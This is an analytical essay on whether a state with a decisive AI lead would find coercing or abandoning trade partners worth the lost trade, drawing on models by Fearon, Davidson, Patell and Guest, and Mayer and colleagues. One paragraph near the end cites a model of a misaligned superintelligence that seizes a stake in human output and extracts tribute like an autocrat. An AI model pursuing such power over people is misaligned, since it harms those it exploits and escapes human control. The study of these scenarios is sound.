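# Whether the gains from a decisive AI lead would outweigh the trade lost by coercing or abandoning partners

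## The comparison between what a lead could gain and what trade is worth

States that trade with each other usually lose something when they fight or break their agreements, because goods stop arriving and customers stop buying. Writers on politics and economics have argued for almost three centuries that this loss restrains governments. Advanced artificial intelligence has raised a doubt about that argument, because a state far ahead of all others in AI might gain so much by using its lead against them that the lost trade would matter little, even though it still needed foreign goods and customers.

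Suppose the leader is the United States. American firms design the most advanced AI chips and run the large cloud services, but companies in allied countries dominate the stages in between. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists firms in South Korea and Japan, ASML in the Netherlands (which makes the machines that print chips), and above all the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan. The United States could also lose foreign customers. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and almost every other state gets frontier AI through programming interfaces and cloud services.

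Suppose that Washington has promised its partners not to use its AI against them, and that a few years later its systems are far better than theirs. It could, for example, demand a cut of TSMC's profits or a veto over ASML's customers, and threaten to disable the partners' networks if they refuse. The partners might comply, or they might stop shipping chips and machines and look elsewhere for AI services. The threat would be coercion, the use of threats or force to make another state give something up. It would also be defection, which means breaking an agreement or a promise of restraint once doing so becomes advantageous. Whether Washington would benefit depends on how large the gain is, how likely the threat is to succeed, and what Washington would lose by making it.

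### Lost trade as a restraint

Montesquieu wrote in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that "two nations which trade together make themselves reciprocally dependent", and he thought that commerce naturally inclined them to peace. Marginal Revolution's *Peace and Free Trade* (2025) recounts similar arguments by Kant and the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden. Economists now put the idea in terms of the opportunity cost of war, the difference between what a country can consume in peace and in war. Lost trade is part of that cost, so the more two countries trade, the more each gives up by fighting.

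The best-known version before the First World War came from the journalist Norman Angell, and it has two halves that are worth keeping apart. Modern wealth, Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, argued, rests on credit and commercial contract. A conqueror who confiscates property undermines the credit that gives the property its value, and because finance crosses borders, the collapse reaches the conqueror too. A conqueror who leaves property alone gains nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell pointed out, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. So Angell was claiming both that conquest does great economic damage to the victor and that there is next to nothing to win. A technology that made the winnings large would leave the first claim standing and remove the second. (Angell called war futile, not impossible, and Europe went to war five years later.)

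Modern economists are less sure that the prospect of losing trade does much to deter war. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, finds the mechanism natural but questions whether even billions of dollars in lost commerce matter much compared with casualties and destruction. The historical record that Thoenig assembles is mixed. The late nineteenth century had open trade and many military conflicts, and both declined between the world wars. After 1945 trade grew while conflicts became rarer, but there was no clear further fall in conflicts when trade expanded greatly after 1990. The pattern is clearer for military spending, which has tended to shrink as world trade has grown. These correlations don't show whether trade kept the peace or peace let trade grow.

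### A decisive lead and the promise not to use it

The doubt about trade is strongest if AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how proponents of such an advantage expect a state to gain it. They expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, so that a small gap between the leader and its rivals compounds. The leader then uses its better systems to develop military capabilities such as drone swarms, mass-produced missile interceptors, and cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of striking back. Eventually it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself, or get the same result by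 threatening to.

Analysts disagree about whether AI can deliver such an advantage. Patell and Guest themselves stress how many technical conditions would have to hold before the leader could stop worrying about retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a wide range of views. Some analysts fear that AI could locate a rival's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and others expect espionage to erode any lead. But a state needs much less than a decisive advantage to coerce a small partner, so the question about trade still matters even if the sceptics are right.

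Fearon also wrote the standard account of why a promise of restraint is hard to believe, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It considers two states that both know one of them will soon be much stronger. War would harm both, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to it. But the rising state will later be able to demand better terms, and no higher authority exists to hold it to the old ones. The declining state can foresee this, and if the power it expects to lose is large relative to the harm a war would do it, it does better to attack at once. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is not believable because its maker will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

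The problem Fearon describes is hard to solve because it arises even when neither side is lying or mistaken about the other. One of his examples is Russia before 1914, whose leaders might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. The promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have found Austria giving way and kept pushing. Fearon adds that a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept, even if it has no reason to fear invasion. The United States had this fear in 1990, when it saw that Iraq might come to control enough oil to dictate terms to buyers.

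The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) attributed preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory to a common cause, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. In his formal model, bargaining fails when the shift in one period exceeds what the two sides would save by settling. States can adjust the terms of a settlement during a gradual shift, but they might not have time to do so if an AI lead compounded over months. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period just before one state reaches superintelligence.

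A leader that means to keep its word therefore has difficulty proving it, since a leader that means to break it would say the same things. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint until its advantage arrived and then renege. They worry that rivals who foresee this might attack first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless AI programme, but they do not rule it out, since the United States ran that sort of risk over Cuba in 1962. Partners need to consider whether the leader will still find restraint worthwhile after its power has grown, not whether it does today.

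### When exploitation pays

Four quantities are enough to state the leader's choice:

- *G*, the gain from exploitation: what the leader gets by using its lead against others, over and above what it would have had by restraint.
- *p*, the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- *L*, the trade loss: what the leader forgoes through the break in trade, meaning the partial or complete loss of commerce that follows.
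- *K*, the other costs: war damage, retaliation, occupation and lost reputation.

Exploitation pays if

*pG* > *K* + *L*.

It is easy to overestimate *G*, because a leader that keeps its promise still has its AI and will probably grow rich with it. If its output would rise from 100 to 300 without coercion, and to 320 if it also coerced its partners, *G* is 20, not 220. The terms must also cover the same period, so a single seizure should be compared with the total of the yearly trade losses over that period. *K* and *L* are expected costs, so retaliation with a one-in-ten chance of happening counts at a tenth of its size.

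Patell and Guest reach nearly the same inequality by modeling when a state would keep a promise not to exploit a decisive advantage. In their model, a state that exploits its advantage gains *V* and incurs a penalty *m* for breaking its word. An aggressive state keeps the promise only if *V* is no larger than *m*. Success is certain in the model, so *p* is 1, and *m* corresponds to *K* + *L*.

The prospect of losing trade makes the leader hold back only when *pG* is between *K* and *K* + *L*. Below *K*, the other costs alone deter exploitation, so the leader would hold back even if it traded with nobody. Above *K* + *L*, exploitation is worthwhile despite the lost trade. As an illustration, for a leader with an output of 100, other costs of 20 and a trade loss of 5, that range is 20 to 25.

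| Expected gain (*pG*) | Net of other costs (*K* = 20) | Net of lost trade as well (*L* = 5) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −15 | Restraint, with or without trade |
| 22 | 2 | −3 | Restraint, because of trade |
| 60 | 40 | 35 | Exploitation pays |

The trade loss changes the decision when the expected gain is between 20 and 25, a range as wide as the loss itself. The prizes that fall in this range depend on the chance of success. They are between 40 and 50 if the chance is one in two, and between 80 and 100 if it is one in four.

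Trade can become irrelevant because *G* grows, as in the table's last row, or because *L* shrinks. If the trade loss fell from 5 to 1, the band would run only from 20 to 21, and the expected gain of 22 that trade had deterred the leader from pursuing would now be worth pursuing. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a scenario of this kind, in which robots and cheap solar power make states more self-sufficient and diplomacy through trade loses its force. Even a leader that imported as much as ever could find the loss small if its economy had grown much larger.

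In the remaining case, the other costs, *K*, are large enough to deter the leader on their own. If *K* were 70, the leader would turn down an expected gain of 60 whatever happened to its trade. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious candidate for such a cost. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check even on technologically very powerful states.

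*K* and *p* tend to move together, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to human-level AI, gives a formula for the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of disarming the rival, *D* the damage if the strike fails, and *I* a fixed outlay. Put *I* at 5 and *D* at 50. At even odds the prize has to reach 60. At nine chances in ten it has to reach only about 11, because success has become likelier and retaliation rarer at the same time. A true decisive strategic advantage would push this to the limit, with *p* close to 1 and *K* close to 0. The band would then run from nothing up to *L*. Trade would be the last restraint left, and it would deter only those demands that were worth less to the leader than the trade itself.

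### How much trade breaks

*L* also depends on what the leader does, since coercion, defection and war need not reduce trade equally. Thoenig collects estimates of how far trade falls. In one study covering 1870 to 1997, which includes both world wars, trade between belligerents dropped by 85 per cent and their trade with uninvolved countries by 12 per cent, and recovery took about ten years. Another study, of the period after 1950, counted lesser military disputes as well as wars and found a drop of 38 per cent between the parties, with no effect on outsiders. When France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq in 2003, trade between France and the United States fell by about 9 per cent, with no sanctions and no risk of war between them. Much trade may continue even after fighting. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7 per cent in 2012 to 9.9 per cent in 2016, after the conflict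 of 2014, but Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner. These figures describe trade flows between particular countries, not the loss to a leader's whole economy, which depends on how easily it could replace the goods.

A successful threat may interrupt very little trade, because the partner gives in and keeps shipping. The leader can even use a partner's dependence on trade to coerce it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the founding idea, in 1945, that a large state draws smaller partners into trade with it and then exploits their dependence. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, likewise observes that control over bottlenecks in AI supply may confer power that does not derive directly from military superiority.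 Taiwan and the Netherlands also control such bottlenecks, so a threat could still provoke them to cut off supplies.

Each course of action therefore needs its own *K* and *L*. Suppose that the leader would lose 20 in damage and 5 in trade from a war, as before, but only 4 from retaliation and harm to its reputation and 1 in trade from a threat. An expected gain of 10 would be twice the total loss of 5 from the threat, but well short of the 25 from the war.

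## The case that a decisive AI lead makes trade losses negligible

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligent AI to do the work of a vast number of scientists and engineers and, as robotics improved, to automate physical labour too. He thought growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year, and that within a decade the leading economies would dwarf those behind. His concern was military rivalry with China, not what a leader would lose by breaking with its trading partners. But if one economy outgrew all the others by that much, it is not obvious why the prospect of losing their trade would still deter it from coercing or abandoning them.

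### Why a promise weakens as the leader grows

A state can make a promise of restraint more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would do enough to reassure the rivals of a state that is sure to gain a decisive advantage. The difficulty is what they call the power shift problem: the cost has to matter to the much stronger state that will later decide whether to keep the promise. If AI brings massive growth, sums that look very large today may look trivial by then. As an illustration, a trade loss of $300 billion a year is 1 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. If the economy grew twentyfold and the loss stayed the same, it would be 0.05 per cent. (The loss might well grow too, if trade expanded along with the economy.)

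Following the political scientist Kai Quek, Patell and Guest divide costs into four kinds, based on when a state incurs them and whether its later conduct affects them.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Disgrace after a public promise |
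| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets in the hands of a third party |

The model shows why sunk-cost signals fail. A state that may be restrained or aggressive gives up *m* to send a signal. A rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack before the state gains a decisive advantage. If the rival attacks, each side loses *c*. If it doesn't, an aggressive state can later gain *V* by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained state would gain nothing by doing so.

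If *V* is 60, *c* is 20, and the signal is a sunk cost of 15, an aggressive state ends up with 45 if it exploits its advantage and −15 if it refrains. The difference is 60, the same as without the signal, so the sunk cost gives the state no reason to refrain.

Sunk costs could still show a rival which type of state it faces if only restrained states were willing to incur them, but an aggressive state is willing to incur more. A restrained state would spend up to 20 to avoid an attack in which it would lose 20. An aggressive state would spend up to 80, because avoiding the attack also preserves its chance of gaining 60. An aggressive state will therefore copy any signal that a restrained state would be willing to send. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A state that must pay for the upkeep of a base whether or not it behaves well has no additional reason to behave well.

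Tied hands are more promising because the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. Lost trade is such a penalty, at least when the leader can keep its trade by keeping its promise. But the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, which is 60 in the example. A penalty of that size would make even an aggressive state keep its promise, so the rival would no longer need to know which type it faced. Reducible costs, such as assets in escrow, must also be at least that large.

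Patell and Guest think the usual penalties for breaking a promise would probably not deter a state with a decisive AI lead. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how they treated it. Patell and Guest think a state that ruled as a tyrant would still give up the standing it could have had by simply outgrowing and out-innovating its adversaries, but they doubt that this loss alone would be enough to deter it.

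A leading state's intentions can also change after a sincere promise. Elections bring in new people, and power may alter the aims of those who hold it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The rival holds back from attacking only if *qD* is no larger than *c*, where *q* is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, *D* is the harm the rival would then suffer, and *c* is the harm it would suffer from war. A rival that thought domination ten times as bad as war would attack if it put the chance of such a change above one in ten.

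These results describe the hardest case, in which a decisive advantage is certain to arrive. Patell and Guest do not predict that the United States would coerce anyone, and they think restraint is worth trying. Rivals need less reassurance the more they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to use it against them. If they expect to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.

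The paper is about threats to adversaries' survival, and its results apply less strongly to demands on trading partners. A share of TSMC's profits is worth far less than mastery over China, so a much smaller penalty would deter the leader from demanding it. Lost trade might be a large enough penalty.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not have to threaten anyone. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output just by growing faster than everyone else. (RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a similar lead that keeps widening through feedback.)

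Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, which means that the growth rate stays about the same as the economy gets larger. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. In his simplest model output follows a hyperbolic equation,

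*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The following figures are for two economies that start at 2 and 1, with *k* at 0.01 and time in years.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
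|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

If growth had been exponential at equal rates, the leader's share would have stayed at 67 per cent. The equation gives infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

Davidson also explains the effect as a fixed lead in time. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead of it at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader remains 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other country's. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

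Trade complicates this, because countries that trade extensively grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks that the United States might come to produce more than half of world output alone. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the United States to about 70 per cent. This is a weak precedent, since Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to a majority. The alternative is an alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which by Davidson's figures together already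 produce slightly more than half of world output.

If the lead depends on an alliance, the argument better supports giving up trade with rivals than coercing partners. An American bloc with a bare majority could stop trading with China and keep its majority, but it would lose that majority if Washington coerced the Europeans and they left.

Davidson thinks breaking off trade would do significant economic damage, since no country makes everything it needs. As an illustration, he supposes that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent afterwards and could still outgrow the rest. This relies on output falling by the same proportion everywhere. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to a half, a leader that had started with 60 out of 100 would be left with 20, the same as the rest of the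 world combined, and would no longer have the majority the plan depended on.

Davidson argues that a government would accept such a loss because its economy would already be growing at an unprecedented rate, so it could make up the loss quickly and then enjoy lasting dominance. It could also reduce its trade gradually, which he finds especially plausible. Its output would then grow more slowly but never fall. A dominant leader might then claim the resources of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that controlled the rest would keep its lead even if others eventually caught up in technology.

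In this argument, the leader makes itself poorer, at least for a while, to gain a larger share of world output. A government that cared only about its citizens' consumption would have little reason to do this in the short run. In the long run it might end up richer, if world output levelled off and it held most of the total. But Davidson adds that continued trade might let world output reach a higher level, which could eliminate even the long-run gain. The argument is therefore strongest for a leader that values its position relative to others for its own sake, or fears what they would do with more power.

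Davidson's biggest doubt is whether the leader could stop its technology from spreading. Copying is easier than inventing, which is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. He thinks the announcement alone of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Foreign developers can also train their own models on the outputs of any system they can access, and foreign engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

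American companies would have strong reasons to help other countries. Davidson expects AI's mental labour to be most valuable when combined with manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory as they built a new kind of robot, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that its own companies were competing to make. Copying would protect other countries less if the leader's products became obsolete before anyone could reproduce them, but that would require a large and lasting gap in AI itself.

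Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort. A small group that had seized power might try, but he thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

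### Conquest when labour is cheap

*AGI & War*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, responds to a suggestion by the economist Garett Jones that even greater power might not change how the strong treat the weak, since very powerful states and people already generally trade with very weak ones instead of destroying them.

*AGI & War* answers that AI would change what there is to take. Today most of the value of production goes to people. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but making an occupied population work for its benefit would be extremely hard. The attempt would destroy much of what Mexicans produce, and the United States would lose an important trading partner. The land, minerals and machinery alone are not worth the trouble. This is close to Angell's view that Germany gained nothing from the wealth of Alsace.

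According to the post, once AI can do any job, wages fall to the cost of running an AI that does the same work. People then live on income from property, which is much easier to seize than skill, and resources become expensive relative to labour. The post draws the horrifying conclusion that the United States could annex Mexico, kill its population and put copies of its own AI systems to work in their place. Production and trade with the territory would continue. The gain from exploitation would therefore rise while the trade loss shrank.

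This would also weaken Angell's point that confiscation destroys the credit that property values depend on. A lithium mine run by the conqueror's own machines produces lithium whatever happens to the local banks. Angell's other point, that a financial collapse would spread to the conqueror, is harder to dismiss as long as the conqueror's banks and investors have money in the country.

The post offers no estimates and barely discusses what a war might destroy. Mineral deposits would survive an invasion, but chip factories might not, and Dutch and Taiwanese firms could sabotage their own equipment. The post's premise also conflicts with Davidson's picture, in which American AI needs foreign workers and is worth most in combination with them. As long as AI needs those workers, conquest risks destroying what the conqueror wants. Conquest becomes attractive in the way the post describes only after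 machines have replaced them. If the leader still depended on other countries at that stage, it would be for land, raw materials and capital, which it might be able to take by force.

Even a conqueror that could replace everyone might prefer to leave people in place and tax them. In a simple model by Thompson (2025), a misaligned superintelligence that wants wealth and has no rivals has a stake in everything humans produce, so it behaves like a rational autocrat instead of ravaging them. The model is about AI systems, not states, and it assumes that humans still produce something worth taking, which Thompson expects to stop being true. If the reasoning carries over to states, the leader's partners would escape destruction but might have to pay tribute indefinitely.

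### Partners that keep trading after coercion

A leader that collects tribute needs its partners to keep producing and, usually, trading. They may do so even if they resent it, because they need the trade more than the leader does. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman recalled that his 1945 work was about such inequalities and how a state might manipulate them.

A leader with an output of 100 and a partner with an output of 10 might each gain 3 from their trade. The gain is 3 per cent of the leader's output and 30 per cent of the partner's. If the leader demands 1 and threatens to end the trade otherwise, the partner does better to pay 1 than to lose 3. If anger then led the partner to stop trading, it would still lose 3. So the leader gains 1 and *L* is zero.

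The partner might refuse to give in, however, because the leader would also lose 3 per cent by carrying out the threat. Unequal dependence makes the threat more believable, since a loss of 3 per cent is much easier to bear than one of 30 per cent. The leader would be in a stronger position if it wanted to make an example of one partner to impress the others, or if it could threaten something that harmed it less than a break in trade, such as a cyberattack.

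Trade data give some support to the idea that a country gains power over partners that depend on its exports. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measured how much more one country depended on another's exports than the reverse, for pairs of countries between 2001 and 2021. They gave more weight to goods with a low trade elasticity, which buyers can't easily get elsewhere. They compared this measure of power with 19 million recorded events between governments, from offers to negotiate to military threats. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, contact and negotiation between them rose by 38 per cent on average in the following year. The effect was larger for goods that were hard to replace.

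These results are weaker evidence that coercion works than they may seem. They show more negotiation, which may not have led to more concessions, and Liu and Yang say that they cannot assess the outcomes because they don't know what would have happened without the contact. They also found that countries protect themselves. When an election in one country worsened its relations with a trading partner, the partner imported less from that country and so became less exposed to its threats. Partners that saw an AI leader becoming more aggressive might do the same, if they could find another supplier.

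It is also unclear whether the United States would be the less dependent side. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), which reports on the same research, China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Taiwan has considerable power over many countries because of its semiconductors. An American lead in AI could reverse this if other countries came to need American AI more than the United States needed their chips. The data end in 2021, before most of the recent growth in AI, so they can't show whether this is happening.

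Davidson's essay for Forethought adds an argument about bargaining, where what each side can get depends on what it would have without a deal. A leader with most of the world's output could break off trade and still outgrow everyone else, despite the loss. The others would suffer a similar loss and keep falling further behind. Both sides would prefer to avoid the loss, so they might agree to keep trading on terms that let the leader outgrow the rest. In that case, the leader would only threaten to break off trade and would not suffer the loss.

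The same reasoning works against a leader with less than half of world output. If the United States stopped trading today and everyone else carried on, its share would shrink, so it cannot make a comparable threat. Competition among American companies would also weaken its position. Davidson thinks a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade. If several companies competed for foreign business, the German factory owners might get most of the gains instead.

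### What the leader would still need

Even if the trade loss *L* were zero, exploitation would be worthwhile only if the expected gain *pG* exceeded the other costs *K*. The case therefore needs a large gain, a high chance of success and tolerable other costs.

The size of the gain is less certain than the growth arguments suggest, because *G* excludes whatever the leader's own AI would have earned it without coercion. The leader Davidson describes gains a larger share of world output, which may or may not make it richer. The conqueror in *AGI & War* gains land and minerals, which are worth a lot only if they have become the main limit on its growth.

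Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the most confident claims about the chance of success. It compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which it puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The comparison shows that a technological lead can overwhelm a large army. It is weaker evidence that coercion would be profitable, because the coalition was driving an army out of Kuwait and did not have to run a hostile country's factories afterwards.

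Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome even a nuclear deterrent, by means such as drone swarms and mass-produced interceptors. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow such projects. If he is wrong, *K* remains prohibitive against Russia or China on any issue that matters enough to them. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons of their own, so a leader could coerce them without overcoming a nuclear deterrent, as long as no nuclear power defended them.

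## The case that trade still restrains a dominant state

The case that trade restrains a dominant state begins with the risk that attacking Taiwan or the Netherlands would cut off chips or chip-making machines the state still needed. In its strongest form, the case is that a dominant state can usually get more by bargaining with its trading partners than by breaking with them, even if the gains from conquest could be large. It therefore does not depend on Angell's claim that conquest brings in next to nothing. A further argument is that much of an AI lead's value may depend on those partners.

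### Bargaining to avoid a war

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) combines a model of world trade with one of diplomacy. Two countries have a dispute, perhaps over a waterway, a territory or national prestige. They can fight, or one can make a concession to avoid war. Both governments know each country's opportunity cost of war, measured as a percentage of its consumption.

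Each government also knows something that the other doesn't, namely how much a war would really hurt it once everything besides consumption is counted. The model assumes that war always makes the two sides worse off in total, even if one of them would gain from it. With nothing hidden, they would therefore always find a settlement. Because some of the cost is hidden, they negotiate as follows:

1. Each government announces what a war would cost it.
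2. If the two announcements add up to more than zero, there is peace, and the side that announced the higher cost concedes half the difference.
3. Otherwise the talks fail and the countries fight.

A government that announces a low cost gives up less, or receives more. So a government with a lot to lose is tempted to play down its losses, and if both go too far the talks collapse. Mayer and colleagues work out the best announcement for each side and derive the chance of peace that results:

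((*a* + *b*) / *η*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the two countries' opportunity costs of war and *η* measures how much they have to hide. Peace is certain once *a* + *b* reaches *η*. On average, the country with cost *b* concedes (*b* − *a*)/2 to the other.

Let *a* be the leader's cost and *b* the partner's, and set *η* at 20. The formulas then give these results, with costs and concessions in per cent of consumption:

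| Leader's cost of war | Partner's cost of war | Chance of peace | Partner's average concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 64% | 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 100% | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 100% | 8 |

In the second row, the leader has less to lose than before and war becomes more likely, which is the danger the previous section described. But the partner's losses matter just as much as the leader's. In the last row, the leader has almost nothing to lose, yet there is still no war because the partner has so much to lose that it gives way. A small trade loss for the leader therefore does not imply that trade will break down.

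This restrains war but not coercion. The partner in the last row keeps the peace by giving up something worth 8 per cent of its consumption, and the leader gets its way without incurring *K* or *L*. Mayer and colleagues similarly find that concessions can be substantial even when war is very unlikely. They estimate that in the mid-1990s China was conceding the equivalent of 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace with the United States. By 2015 the concession had effectively vanished, because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods.

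Mayer and colleagues then use trade data for 2018 to simulate the United States making itself less dependent, through a tariff that raises the cost of importing Chinese goods by 25 per cent. Imports from China fall to about a third of their previous level, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls by about 3 percentage points. China's cost of war falls as well as America's, because China has already lost many of the American customers that a war would have taken away. The joint cost falls by only about 1.5 per cent, but the formula squares that cost, which magnifies the drop. A country that cuts its trade with a rival to suffer less in a war therefore makes the war more likely, which is the paradox of the title. When Mayer and colleagues take this risk into account, the best American tariff on Chinese goods falls from 13 per cent to 8 per cent.

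The 3-point estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect. Nobody can measure how much Washington and Beijing could hide from each other, so Mayer and colleagues chose the value of *η* that makes peace just certain in 2018. If the initial chance of peace is instead 70 per cent or lower, a modest tariff brings a security benefit, because war is likely enough that reducing its cost matters more than preventing it. War damage also makes up most of the cost of war in the model, so trade provides only a small part of the restraint. Finally, the simulated war is conventional and damages both economies alike, which might not be true of a war against a state with a decisive AI lead.

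An AI lead could also give governments more to hide. If the leader had weapons that nobody had seen in use, its partners would find it hard to tell a bluff from a real threat. In the first row of the table, raising *η* from 20 to 25 cuts the chance of peace from 100 per cent to 64 per cent, even though trade stays the same.

### When the prize is dominance

In this model, one country can settle the dispute by handing over the thing at issue. That describes a share of TSMC's profits well but dominance badly, because some concessions make the next demand harder to resist. If Taiwan gave Washington control over its chip exports, it would lose the means to bargain over anything else, and Washington could not easily commit to demanding nothing more. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and it cannot arise in the model because there is only one round of talks.

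Mayer and colleagues find that military superiority alone does not change the chance of peace in a version of their model where the winner of a war takes everything in dispute and the stronger country is more likely to win. The weaker side has to offer more, but peace is just as likely because whatever the stronger side expects to gain from fighting, the weaker side expects to lose.

The result is different if the leader would get something from war that its partner cannot give it. Mayer and colleagues include a version with an autocrat who enjoys waging war, and a taste for dominance would work the same way. Suppose the leader in the third row of the table values subduing its partner at 4, on top of anything the partner could concede. The joint cost falls from 20 to 16, the chance of peace falls to 64 per cent, and the average concession rises from 4 to 6. If the leader valued subduing its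 partner at more than 20, there would be no settlement that both sides preferred to war.

So the bargaining argument is strong when a partner can meet the leader's demands, but weak when the leader wants its partners to be permanently unable to refuse. Such a leader would still lose trade, which is part of the 20, but a large enough prize will exceed that total.

### Trade that has not happened yet

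The calculations so far measure trade at one moment. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that governments care about the trade they expect to have. A state that expects trade to flourish has a reason to keep the peace, and a state that expects to be cut off may fight even if trade is still healthy. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three critical reviews of the book and a reply by Copeland.

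In his reply, Copeland measures a state's dependence as the gap between its output with trade and its output if that trade is cut off. A state that starts with an output of 100 might reach 110 by trading. If its partner then cuts it off, its output falls to 85, because it has specialised in goods for export and no longer makes things it used to make for itself. Its dependence is therefore 25. The less dependent partner might rise only to 107 and fall to 95, a difference of 12. Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a state in this position can rebuild its old industries and return to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals might have reached 115, 120 or 130 by then. In an AI boom, a leader that was growing very fast could recover sooner, but it would also lose more ground to its rivals in each year that recovery took.

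The leader should therefore include trade that has not happened yet in *L*. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, thinks this is simply the correct way to measure the opportunity cost of war. It could make *L* much larger. A leader that gains 3 a year from trade loses 30 over ten years by ending it if the gains would have stayed level, but about 128 if they would have grown by 30 per cent a year. A boom that made today's trade look trivial could therefore make the next decade's trade very valuable.

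Whether trade restrains the leader depends on how much its government cares about the next decade. Copeland assumes that governments value the future as much as the present, an assumption Shea finds troubling. A government that discounted future gains by 30 per cent a year would again face a loss of 30. The gain from exploitation might also grow during the boom, so the larger *L* would have to be weighed against a larger *G*.

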